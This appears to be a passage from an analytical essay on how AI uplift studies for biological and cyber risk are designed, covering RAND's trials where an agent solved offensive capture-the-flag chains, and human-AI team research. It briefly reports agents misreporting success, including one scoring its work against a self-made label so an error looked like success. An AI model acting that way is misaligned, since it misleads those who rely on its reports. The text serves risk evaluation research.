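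There was also no group without AI, so we can't tell whether specialist knowledge would have helped much on this task without it. The teams took 16 hours. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody tested that estimate.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, two specialist teams did slightly better than three generalist teams. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' advantage came from noticing small technical problems. For example, they saw that some resistance genes would interfere with each other, a problem that was not in the model's output.

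Other observations in these cards suggest that expertise helps people catch errors. Mythos 5.1 tended to present optimistic plans and revise them when challenged, so users who knew what to challenge caught more of its mistakes. In chemistry exercises, Mythos 5 was more useful to people with more scientific expertise. Several testers of Mythos Preview thought the model helped most where they knew least, but this impression may be unreliable because, as one expert tester pointed out, people also find it harder to recognise errors outside their own field.

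### Building an expert baseline

All these results depend on whom the researchers counted as experts. Ma and colleagues used people's ratings of their own skill, BCG used job titles, and OpenAI used degrees and laboratory experience. A broad definition makes recruitment easier but tends to lower the expert score, so novices with AI can match it more easily. A very narrow definition can raise the expert score if the few people who qualify helped to write the test.

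*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report the number of participants in a human baseline, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It also asks developers to report what resources the participants had and how their conditions differed from the AI's. Without these details, readers can't tell whether "expert level" means the performance of a leading specialist given a week or a postgraduate given 20 minutes.

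Using only a few experts is a particular problem when they disagree. Three chemistry experts rated, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 had helped them. Two gave it a 3, which corresponds to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that the model is unlikely to replace the expertise needed for novel weapons, but criticises how much that judgement relies on a handful of experts.

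#### Average experts and the best expert

Researchers also have to decide whether to use the experts' average score or their best. Suppose experts' scores on a test follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. On average, the best of five experts will score about 67, and the best of fifty about 84. A model that scores 75 would usually beat the best of five but lose to the best of fifty. The average doesn't tend to rise as the sample grows, so it is a better basis for comparing studies. The best score is useful for testing whether the model exceeds what any available person can do.

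Anthropic uses several standards to compare its models with people. On SecureBio's virology test, it calls a result notable if the model reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. On an RNA sequence design task, it compares the model with both the top quarter of 57 people and the best person. Mythos Preview's average score was in the top quarter but below the best person's. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model could match the top performers in the US job market, which is true only if "top performers" means roughly the best quarter.

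Those 57 people came from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company that has used the task since 2018, apparently to assess job candidates. Candidates probably try harder than volunteers paid a flat fee. But a candidate pool also includes people the company would turn down, and some candidates took the test years before useful language models existed.

The conditions were also unequal. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a limit of one million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The *Review* estimates that people's resources were worth two to ten times the model's. With a larger budget, the model might have outperformed the best person. The same choices about people, pay and time affect the human baselines used to estimate how long a task AI systems can complete.

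### Should risk assessments study novices or experts?

Biosecurity researchers disagree about whether uplift to novices or to experts is a better indicator of catastrophic risk. Some argue for studying experts because trained people know what to ask a model and can tell when it is wrong, so a new capability should help them first. If a company waits until untrained people succeed in a trial, the model may already have been helping more capable people for some time.

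Some past cases support this argument. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior army biodefence researcher. Attackers like these may lack one piece of knowledge or get stuck on one step, and a language model can often help with such problems.

The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if they could. There would then be 300 would-be attackers among 300 million people, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. If AI raised the experts' chance of success from 10% to 50%, the expected number of successful attackers would increase by 0.08. Raising the novices' chance by 0.027 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,750, would have the same effect.

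The arithmetic is a good reason to worry about novices, but trials are a poor way to measure success rates this low. If novices succeeded 1 time in 3,750, a trial would need about 11,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Active Site's trial had 153 participants and could not exclude an uplift of several percentage points. So most of the measurable evidence could come from experts even if novices account for most of the added risk.

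The example assumes that experts and novices are equally willing to attack and would do equal damage. If an expert's attack were 100 times as harmful, AI would have to raise the novices' chance by 2.7 percentage points to add as much expected harm. No trial so far could reliably detect even that increase. Anthropic avoids choosing between the groups by setting separate thresholds, one for people with basic technical training who might make known weapons and one for capable groups that might make new and far more destructive ones.

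There isn't much evidence that experts benefit first. OpenAI's trial seems to show that they do, but only its experts had the unrestricted model. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, the people with the least coding experience gained the most on coding and statistics, but competent coders with ChatGPT still came closest to the data scientists, finishing about 5 points behind on both tasks. For a dangerous task, the level people reach matters more than how much they gain.

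The early-warning argument also weakens as agents improve. It assumes that skilled users get more out of a model than unskilled ones, which the average scores in the Mythos Preview trial did not show. If an agent can do a whole task by itself, novices and experts gain that ability as soon as they get access, so a trial with experts gives no early warning. Running the agent alone before release could still give one, without recruiting experts.

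## A cyber trial and its repetition with an agent doing the work

In 2026, RAND published two studies that used the same cybersecurity challenges. In the first, people attempted them either with chatbots or without AI, and nearly everyone failed the harder ones. In the second, researchers gave the challenges to an agent, which solved them all. RAND concluded that AI agents put offensive cyber capabilities within reach of novices, but the second study included no novices.

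### The trial with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted simulated attacks on computer systems. Half could use chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Some participants were novices. The others had technical skills, and some of them had a background in cybersecurity.

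The trial used three attack chains, each a series of questions that led participants through an attack from beginning to end. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated effects of AI access on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant for either novices or technical participants.

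An 18-point uplift would matter if it were real, but a trial of this size is too small to show whether it is. Suppose AI raised the novices' completion rate from 30% to 48%, and each arm had about 39 novices, a quarter of the participants. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −3 to +39 points. Reliably detecting an 18-point difference would take about 110 novices per arm.

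Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain for novices may be a sign of "skill-levelling", in which AI helps the least skilled people most. The evidence for this is weaker still, because it depends on the difference between two gains that are each uncertain. With 39 people in every group, the 13-point gap between the tiers would have a margin of error of about ±30 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that testing whether an effect varies between groups takes about four times the sample needed to test the effect itself.

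Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither estimate was statistically significant. Both also leave out everyone who failed, which can hide part of the benefit. For example, two novices might finish in four hours each without AI. With AI, those two might finish in one hour each, and two weaker novices who would otherwise have failed might finish in six hours each. The average would fall only from 4 hours to 3.5, although AI made the first two four times as fast.

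Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those, about a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured what people could do with safeguards switched on, and the refusals slowed them down.

### Help with starting and help with finishing

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would help people at every stage.

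AI can raise the completion rate by the same amount whether it helps novices get started or helps them finish. Suppose that without AI, 40% of novices get past the first questions and half of those finish, so 20% complete the chain. Completion would rise to 38% if AI raised the share who get past the first questions to 76% and changed nothing later, or if it left that share at 40% and raised the later success rate from 50% to 95%.

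If only one in twenty of the people who get started on a harder chain can finish it, the same onboarding help raises the completion rate from 2% to about 4%, and almost everyone in both arms of a trial would fail. That is roughly what happened in RAND's trial. Active Site's laboratory results were similar, in that chatbots seem to have helped people make progress without helping many more of them finish.

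Comparing success rates at each stage isn't enough to separate the two kinds of help, because the people who reach a later stage are no longer a random group. AI may help weaker participants get past the first questions. If they then do as well as the stronger participants who got there without AI, AI has probably helped them with execution too.

With an agent, the distinction matters less, because software that carries out every step needs no motivation to continue.

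### The same challenges with an agent

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and model usage cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used plain prompts that contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and they intervened only to get around programs that had stopped responding.

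| | Trial, 2025–26 | Follow-up, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others from 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Interface | Chatbot that advised a person | Agent that did the work |
| Operator | Recruited novices and technical participants | RAND researchers |
| Time | Eight hours available | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody succeeded | The agent solved them |

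The model, the interface and the operator all changed at once, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. There is some evidence that each matters.

Models had improved. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that models can complete rapidly longer security tasks, and AISI has seen newer models get further through the same simulated company network. The interface can also affect results. In the Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, an unpolished voice and video system made some of the participants' problems worse.

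*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a small study of a computer science student using an agent built on older models, mostly Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7. RAND's trial also included Sonnet 3.7. The student, one of the paper's two authors, had about six years' experience of running computer systems but none of hacking. She solved four of five challenges and gave up on the other after ten hours and twenty attempts. One of the four took her seven hours, partly because the agent couldn't operate a necessary tool and she had to do a calculation by hand. People who had tried that challenge in a national competition reported an average of 1.8 hours.

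One person's experience can't show what novices in general would do, and her background probably helped. But it gives reason to doubt that any agent would have been enough in 2025, and it suggests that the newer models in RAND's follow-up made a large difference, though the challenges were not the same.

### Does the result carry over to novices?

Even without a control group, the follow-up by Sperisen and colleagues shows that an agent available to the public by April 2026 could do these tasks cheaply, quickly and with very little help. That makes the trial's results a poor guide to current risk, because RAND's participants, including the technical ones, had mostly failed the harder chains with eight hours and a chatbot.

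Their claim about novices goes further, and no novice tested it. They argue that if the prompts contained no expertise and the interventions needed none, a novice could have supplied both. This is quite persuasive, because a novice could paste in the instructions that RAND gave its participants, and a failed run costs a few dollars. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a real attacker who often gave agents only vague prompts.

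However, an operator can use what they know without typing it. All four RAND researchers had worked on the original trial, so they presumably knew that every challenge had a solution and roughly what progress looked like. They could leave the agent alone when its approach was sensible. A novice might interrupt it, direct it to something irrelevant, accept a false report of success or give up when it produced no output for a long time. In Zhang and colleagues' biology study, people often scored lower than the models they were using.

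Researchers who act as their own participants also have a stake in the result. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five participants, all co-authors of the paper, tested how much an agent helped them reproduce published research. They acknowledged that their expectations could have affected the outcome, and published detailed terminal logs so that others could check. Expectations are less likely to have affected RAND's result because a challenge is either solved or not, but a researcher who expects the agent to succeed may be more willing to restart it.

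Getting the agent running is another obstacle. Sperisen and colleagues limit their claim to people who can install Claude Code, and point out that chatbots can help with the installation. That seems right, but a study that begins with a working installation leaves out novices who would never manage to install the agent.

The challenges also differ from real attacks. They were Capture the Flag exercises, in which success means finding text hidden in a practice system. Each system is built to be solvable and has no defenders, and finding the text confirms that the attack worked. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". They also say that such exercises may be close to saturation, and that future tests should probably include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Newer agents make this more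 urgent. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have now completed AISI's hardest simulated network. Adding novices to RAND's follow-up would test whether they can operate the agent, but not whether they could break into a defended company.

### Four arms that would separate the causes

Four further arms, all using the same challenges and the same newer model, would show much more clearly why the results changed:

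- Novices use the newer model as a chatbot. Comparing them with the novices who had 2025 chatbots shows what better models add when a person still does the work.
- Novices use the agent. Comparing them with novices who have the newer chatbot shows what the agent's ability to act adds.
- An operator runs the agent under a fixed script. Comparing this with novices who use the agent shows whether their own decisions help or hurt.
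- The agent runs with no help after the opening prompt. Comparing this with the scripted arm shows how much the small interventions were worth.

This follows the recommendation in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) to test agents by holding the model and the task fixed and varying the arrangement around them.

The scripted arm is the least familiar of the four. Before the first run, the researchers write down everything the operator may do. The opening prompt could be the participants' own instructions, copied word for word. If nothing has appeared on the screen for ten minutes, the operator stops the process and tells the agent to continue. The run ends after three such restarts or after two hours. The operator gives no hints and makes no other decisions, so it doesn't matter whether they are a security expert.

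The results could fall into several patterns. These success rates are invented, for a chain that almost nobody completed with a 2025 chatbot.

| Novices, newer chatbot | Novices, agent | Agent, fixed script | Agent, no help | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 90% | 88% | RAND's inference holds. Novices can use the agent, and its ability to act is what they needed. |
| 85% | 90% | 90% | 88% | The inference holds, but better advice would have been nearly enough by itself. |
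| 5% | 30% | 90% | 88% | The agent can do the task, but novices obstruct it or fail to set it going. |
| 5% | 30% | 90% | 10% | The agent needs simple help, which most novices don't think to give. |
| 5% | 25% | 25% | 20% | RAND's researchers supplied skill that the script leaves out, or they had lucky runs. |
| 5% | 70% | 25% | 20% | Novices contribute something that the script doesn't. |

In the third and fourth rows, novices could catch up by copying the script from a website. But in the fifth row, RAND's claim would be wrong for now, because success would depend on an operator who knew what to do.

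The most useful of these arms is also fairly small and quick to run. Since hardly anyone completed the harder chains with a chatbot, a small group of novices with the agent could be enough to show a large change. If 12 out of 15 succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would be about 52% to 96%. The novices would have to be new and recruited in the same way as before, but each would be needed for only a few hours. The chatbot arm is slower, because people have to do the work themselves. Researchers could get an early indication of its result by putting the 2025 participants' questions to a newer model, much as Rodriguez and colleagues compared older and newer models' advice on laboratory work. However, this can't show what participants would have asked next after receiving better answers.

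The four arms leave one combination untested, the 2025 models running as agents. The agent might help only when the model is good enough to direct it, in which case neither change alone would have done much. Running an older model under the same script would test this without recruiting anyone. Results from even a complete set of arms would apply only to these challenges and models, and *Principles and Guidelines* advises treating any single study as evidence about one specific configuration.

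### Recording the help

"Minimal human oversight" can include interventions that require very different amounts of security knowledge, even if each might take ten seconds and a single line of typing. Restarting a frozen program requires none, while noticing that the agent has been attacking the wrong part of a system requires a good deal.

Researchers should therefore log every intervention, recording when it happened, what the operator saw and typed, why they typed it and what the agent did next. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends matching the records to the problem the evaluator wants to diagnose. To find hidden human skill, researchers need the operator's reasons as well as the agent's actions. They also need to record when the operator considered stepping in but decided against it.

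Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, provide an unusually complete example from materials science. Their system of agents ran a research project for about two weeks and made 13,679 tool calls (requests to run a program or use some other tool). People could intervene only through recorded messages, approvals and rejections, and did so 16 times:

| Intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| Setting the initial task | 1 |
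| Correcting a local problem | 3 |
| Restricting the method | 1 |
| Steering the goal | 2 |
| Approving or settling a decision | 9 |

Two of the sixteen interventions steered the goal. They could have mattered more than the rest combined, even among thousands of actions, but the count alone can't show whether they did. Fei and colleagues also turned each technical fix into a reusable instruction for the agents, and the same problem never came back. RAND could presumably do the same with hung processes, using a few lines of code to restart a frozen program. An agent that needed only that help would then need none, so it would be unwise to treat the need for it as a lasting barrier.

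*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies people's involvement by role. From most to least involved, the roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper proposes an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first tries a set of tasks without help, and a person then becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches a set score. The final round is meant to show the minimum help the agent needs.

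This is a sensible way to organise the work, but it has two weaknesses for uplift studies. Each round gives the agent another try, so it may pass the second round through luck, and the success would be wrongly attributed to the extra help. Repeating each level several times would reduce this problem. A person's role is also a poor guide to their skill. For example, an approver needs no training to click "yes" every time, but may need years of it to recognise and reject a flawed plan.

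For studies of novices, it makes more sense to sort interventions by the skill they require. Three classes would probably be enough: mechanical help such as restarting a process, general computing knowledge such as repairing an installation, and knowledge of the task's field. Two people who don't know whether the run succeeded could classify each intervention separately, since raters who know it succeeded may be tempted to call a hint trivial.

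Researchers can then report success with and without each class of help. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts. It succeeds 9 times unaided, 7 times after only a restart and twice after a hint that required security knowledge, and it fails twice. Its success rate is 90% with all help, 80% without the expert hints and 45% with no help. A novice would be more likely to reach the 80% rate than the 90% rate.

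The two lower figures are minimums, because the agent might have recovered without the help. Researchers could measure the value of the help directly by saving a copy of the system whenever the operator wants to step in, then continuing one copy with the intervention and one without it. This works for an agent in a simulated network but not for a person, who can't forget the first attempt.

### When one run helps the next

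Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. They treat this as a risk because an agent may be able to exploit a system that was not fully repaired after an earlier break-in.

It is also a problem for the measurements. The second model's result doesn't show that it could have solved the whole challenge, and its time and cost understate what starting from scratch would take. This probably has little effect on the main conclusion, because even if the true cost of solving all the challenges were ten times higher, it would still be under $200.

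Whether the runs are independent matters more for estimating how reliably an agent succeeds. Six successes in six independent runs would give a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 100%. If three of those runs relied on progress left by the others, only three would count as independent successes, and the lower end would fall to about 29%.

Researchers should restore the target to a clean copy before every run, delete the agent's notes and files, and check that nothing remains. A trial with novices needs the same precaution. If participants share a practice system, one person's agent could finish work that another's began, and a novice without AI could benefit from the work of an agent in the other arm. Each participant should have a separate copy. If that is impossible, researchers should assign everyone who shares a system to the same arm and analyse them as a group.

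## Why a person with a model can do worse than the model alone

People often do worse with a model than the model does alone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, biology novices using a model did worse than the model alone on several tests. If novices also made an agent's results worse in cyberattacks, RAND's claim that agents put these attacks within reach of novices would not hold.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for positive uplift, where a person does better with the AI than without it, and "synergy" for cases where the pair also does better than the AI alone. When there is augmentation but no synergy, the AI alone does at least as well as the pair, so leaving the person out would not make the result worse.

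### What the reviews found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two did better alone.

| Experiments | Pair minus the better member (g) | 95% confidence interval |
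|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

Only 34 results came from creative tasks, so the gain there could be zero, although it differs significantly from the loss on decisions. Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a much larger difference than the type of task. In one set of experiments in the review, an AI system was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help, still below the AI alone. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with help, which was better than either the people or the AI alone.

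Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, this would be a problem for novices, who are usually worse at the task than a capable model.

Part of the average loss may be an artefact of picking the better member after seeing the scores. With 50 people per arm and two equally good members whose scores are equally noisy, picking this way would lower the pair's result by about 0.08, which is too small to explain the loss of 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

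The problem does not seem to be fading, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23. In a later synthesis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs of a person and an AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outlying experiments. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work and included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the latest models.

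Only 54 of the 451 experiments in *AutoAnalysis* tested the model alone, so most could show that people did better with AI, but not whether adding a person improved on the model's own results. A person and an AI working together did better when they handled different parts of the task. That may be a reason to divide the work, but those experiments could have differed from the rest in other ways.

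*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten eligible studies and found that clinicians with a model did not consistently beat the model alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI. In all six settings into which it divided the 8,723 judgements, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians without it but lower than the AI alone.

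With the model's help, the clinicians closed 14% to 43% of the gap between their own score and the model's on X-rays, and 68% to 80% on melanoma. The share of the gap closed is (NA − N) / (A − N), where N is the person's score alone, A is the model's score alone and NA is the pair's score.

### Doctors and patients with chatbots

The best-known example is a trial from late 2023, described in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty US doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis.

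The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% over three runs. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, though the interval was wide (2 to 30). The researchers had refined the prompt for those runs, while most of the doctors used language models less than once a month.

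*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not test why the doctors failed to reproduce GPT-4's score. They may have written poor prompts, held on to a first impression or dismissed correct suggestions, but these are still hypotheses. The result doesn't hold for every medical task. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, in which GPT-4 raised 92 doctors' scores on patient-management cases by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

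According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 members of the public in Britain and gave each person one of ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide whether to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. The control group could use whatever they would normally consult at home.

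BJGP Life's *AI in primary care* reports that chatbot users were less likely than the control group to identify a relevant condition and no better at choosing the right level of care. The models did much better when the researchers gave them the same cases directly, so chatbot users also did worse than the models alone at identifying conditions. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025, and Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) announced its publication in *Nature Medicine*.

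#### Newer designs and models

Goh and colleagues' result led another team to build a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with doctors, which they tested in *From Tool to Teammate*. A more recent trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-5 and gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three. People in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could change their answers.

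| Trial | People alone | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General diagnosis, ordinary GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| General diagnosis, GPT-4 set up to collaborate | 75% | 82% and 85% (two ways of working) | 90% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In the first trial, doctors using the model closed only about 11% of the gap between doctors without it and the model alone. The equivalent figure was 47% to 67% in the second trial and 51% in the third. People working with the model scored below the model alone in all three. The comparison is rough because the trials used different people and scoring, but it suggests that the way people work with a model can greatly affect how much they gain from it.

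### Where the score is lost

A pair can miss answers that the model would get right alone. The person may leave out information, ask a poor question, misread the reply, reject it or stop too soon. If the person avoids each of these five problems 90% of the time, independently of the others, the pair keeps only 59% of the model's correct answers.

*Missing information* is a likely problem for patients. Someone with a headache may not know that a stiff neck is worth mentioning, whereas the researchers gave the models complete written cases. An agent that can search records or inspect a computer system avoids this problem for anything it can find there. For a symptom that nobody has written down, it still depends on what the person tells it, even if it asks.

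*A poor question* can lead to a worse answer even when the person gives the model a complete description, for example if they ask for the best answers instead of all the correct ones. Agents avoid much of this problem when the goal is clear, since RAND's agent needed only plain prompts. If the person states the wrong goal, checking the work against that goal won't help.

A person can *misread the reply*, for example by choosing the wrong condition from a list of five or skipping a step in a set of instructions. The resulting loss in performance disappears if the agent carries out the next step itself, but remains wherever the person has to act, as in Active Site's laboratory.

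*Rejecting a correct answer* is the loss with the clearest evidence. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the participant's first answer had been wrong. Participants corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. They didn't have to write a prompt, so poor questions can't explain the remaining errors. An agent avoids this loss if it finishes the task without asking for approval, but the loss returns if a person has to approve every step.

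Showing the model's reasoning may help people decide when to trust it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment in radiology, found that step-by-step reasoning helped doctors judge whether a model was right, and improved their performance more than a list of possible diagnoses did. But in the melanoma data that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed, clinicians gained slightly less from AI with explanations than from AI without them.

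*Stopping early* is harder to measure. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors with GPT-4 spent a median of under nine minutes on each case, slightly less than doctors without it, though the difference could be due to chance. An agent can keep working until its checks pass or its budget runs out, which avoids the loss from stopping early unless the agent declares success too soon or the user interrupts it.

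*Accepting a wrong answer* from the model can make people do worse than they would have done unaided, but it can't explain why the pair does worse than the model, because the model alone would have made the same mistake. This harm was rare in the kidney trial, where a wrong suggestion led someone to change a correct initial answer in only 1 of 69 cases. The 69 apparently include cases in which GPT-5 was right, so the rate among people who saw wrong advice was probably higher.

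An agent can catch some of its own mistakes before anyone sees them, which raises its score both when it works alone and when it works with a person. This works best when the agent can check its work against something outside the model, such as whether a program runs. In Ma and colleagues' study, the agent tested its predictions against a label it had made up, so its high accuracy score made the error look like a success.

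### When the person helps

A person can score higher than a model alone by choosing well between its answer and their own. In the kidney trial, judging by the published counts, the participant's first answer, GPT-5's suggestion or both were right in roughly 90% of responses. A participant who always chose the right answer when either was right would therefore have scored about 90%, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

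Choosing well between the person's answer and the model's requires some sense of which is likely to be right. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) measured how well confidence tracks correctness in image-labelling tasks. The gain from combining the person and the model was 2.1% where they differed least on this measure and 5.8% where they differed most. Confidence was a poor guide to correctness for Zhang and colleagues' novices.

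#### Noticing failure

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom experiment in which 69 participants decided how much stock a shop should order. Each person played three rounds, each under a different arrangement. Higher scores mean more profit.

| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Person, with advice from a standard ordering formula | 0.466 |
| Person, with advice from a language model that also used the formula | 0.534 |
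| Language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Language model alone, using the formula | 0.482 |

People who made the final decision with the model's advice scored about 10% higher than the model alone. They seem to have noticed problems that its advice missed. For example, some orders never arrived, but the formula still counted them as stock on the way. The model didn't always account for this, and people corrected for it by ordering more.

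An average like this can hide what happens to individuals. Suppose half the people would score 0.3 alone and half 0.6, while the model scores 0.5. If the weaker half copy the model and the stronger half ignore it, the average is 0.55, which is higher than both the people's average alone (0.45) and the model's score. Yet nobody has beaten both the model's score and the score they would have got alone. Baek and colleagues calculated that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the round, did beat both.

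When people only gave the model occasional guidance, they did not improve on the model alone. Of the three arrangements, this is the closest to using an agent, so people may stop adding value when they move from making decisions to supervising.

#### Supplying context

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used programming tasks with vague requirements, diagrams or poorly documented old code. Agents alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, 45 experienced programmers working without AI solved 18.89%, and programmers with an agent solved 31.11%. People seem to have helped in large part by interpreting the requirements.

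However, the researchers accepted only types of task that leading models had almost always failed. The agents' low score therefore largely results from this selection, and is weak evidence of how often real work needs a person. Newer agents might also solve many of these tasks. The programmers were experts, so the result doesn't show that a novice could supply the same context.

### Three readings of a model's lead

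Suppose a model scores 90% alone and novices using it score 50%. The novices might catch up with practice, learn to hand over the whole task, or both. The model may also have had an easier test, because somebody else had already turned the problem into a clear question.

There is little good evidence on whether practice with a model helps. In Goh and colleagues' trial, scores with GPT-4 were 5 points higher than without it among doctors who already used language models more than once a month, and half a point lower among the rest, but both estimates are too uncertain to show a real difference. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which doctors who had taken a course in using AI scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without one. The setting may explain some of this large gain.

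A better test would randomly assign some novices to practise with one fixed version of a model for several weeks, then compare them with unpractised novices on new tasks. If practice raised the score from 50% to 85%, inexperience would explain most of the original gap.

Researchers could test delegation by giving everyone the same raw materials and randomly telling half to hand the task to an agent and submit whatever it produces. If that group scored 90% and the others, who worked with the agent, scored 50%, people's interventions would be causing the loss. A third group could choose how much to delegate. Its results would matter for forecasting, because novices who could succeed by leaving the task to the agent may still intervene.

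The ready-made question is a particular concern in medicine. Goh and colleagues warn that clinicians had already selected and summarised the information in their study's cases, whereas in practice a doctor has to interview and examine the patient. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat people in only a third of head-to-head comparisons, and less often as tasks became more realistic.

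Researchers can test this by giving the model the participants' own messages, much as Rodriguez and colleagues did with laboratory advice. If the model's score fell from 90% to 55%, missing information and poor questions would account for 35 of the 40 points lost. If it scored 88%, nearly all the loss would come from what people did with the answers. A stricter test would let the model question the participants, since a good follow-up question might recover information they had left out.

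If practice or delegation can close the gap between a novice with the model and the model alone, the model-alone score is the better forecast for a risk assessment. If the model depended on a question that novices couldn't have written, the score of novices with the model is more realistic, at least until an agent can work out the question. RAND's challenges came with instructions that a novice could paste in, but a real attacker would first have to choose a target and a goal.

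## Hacking competitions and misuse reports

In trials, researchers give participants a goal and randomly choose who gets AI. In hacking competitions and real attacks, people choose their own tools and often try harder than trial participants because they want to win or make money. Competition organizers can also write new challenges, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. Competitions also attract more people than most trials could recruit.

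The disadvantage is that people who choose to use an agent may already be more skilled, or have more time, than people who don't. RAND's randomised cyber trial avoided this self-selection.

### Agents in a student competition

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied a 24-hour capture-the-flag event on a university campus. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and received an AI assistant that they used through a chat window. Just over half of the 41 had little or no knowledge of the subjects involved. The researchers also gave the 17 new challenges to four agent frameworks, programs that let a model plan, run commands and use tools. Each framework ran with the same three Claude models that the participants had, which made twelve agents in all. These are some of their results:

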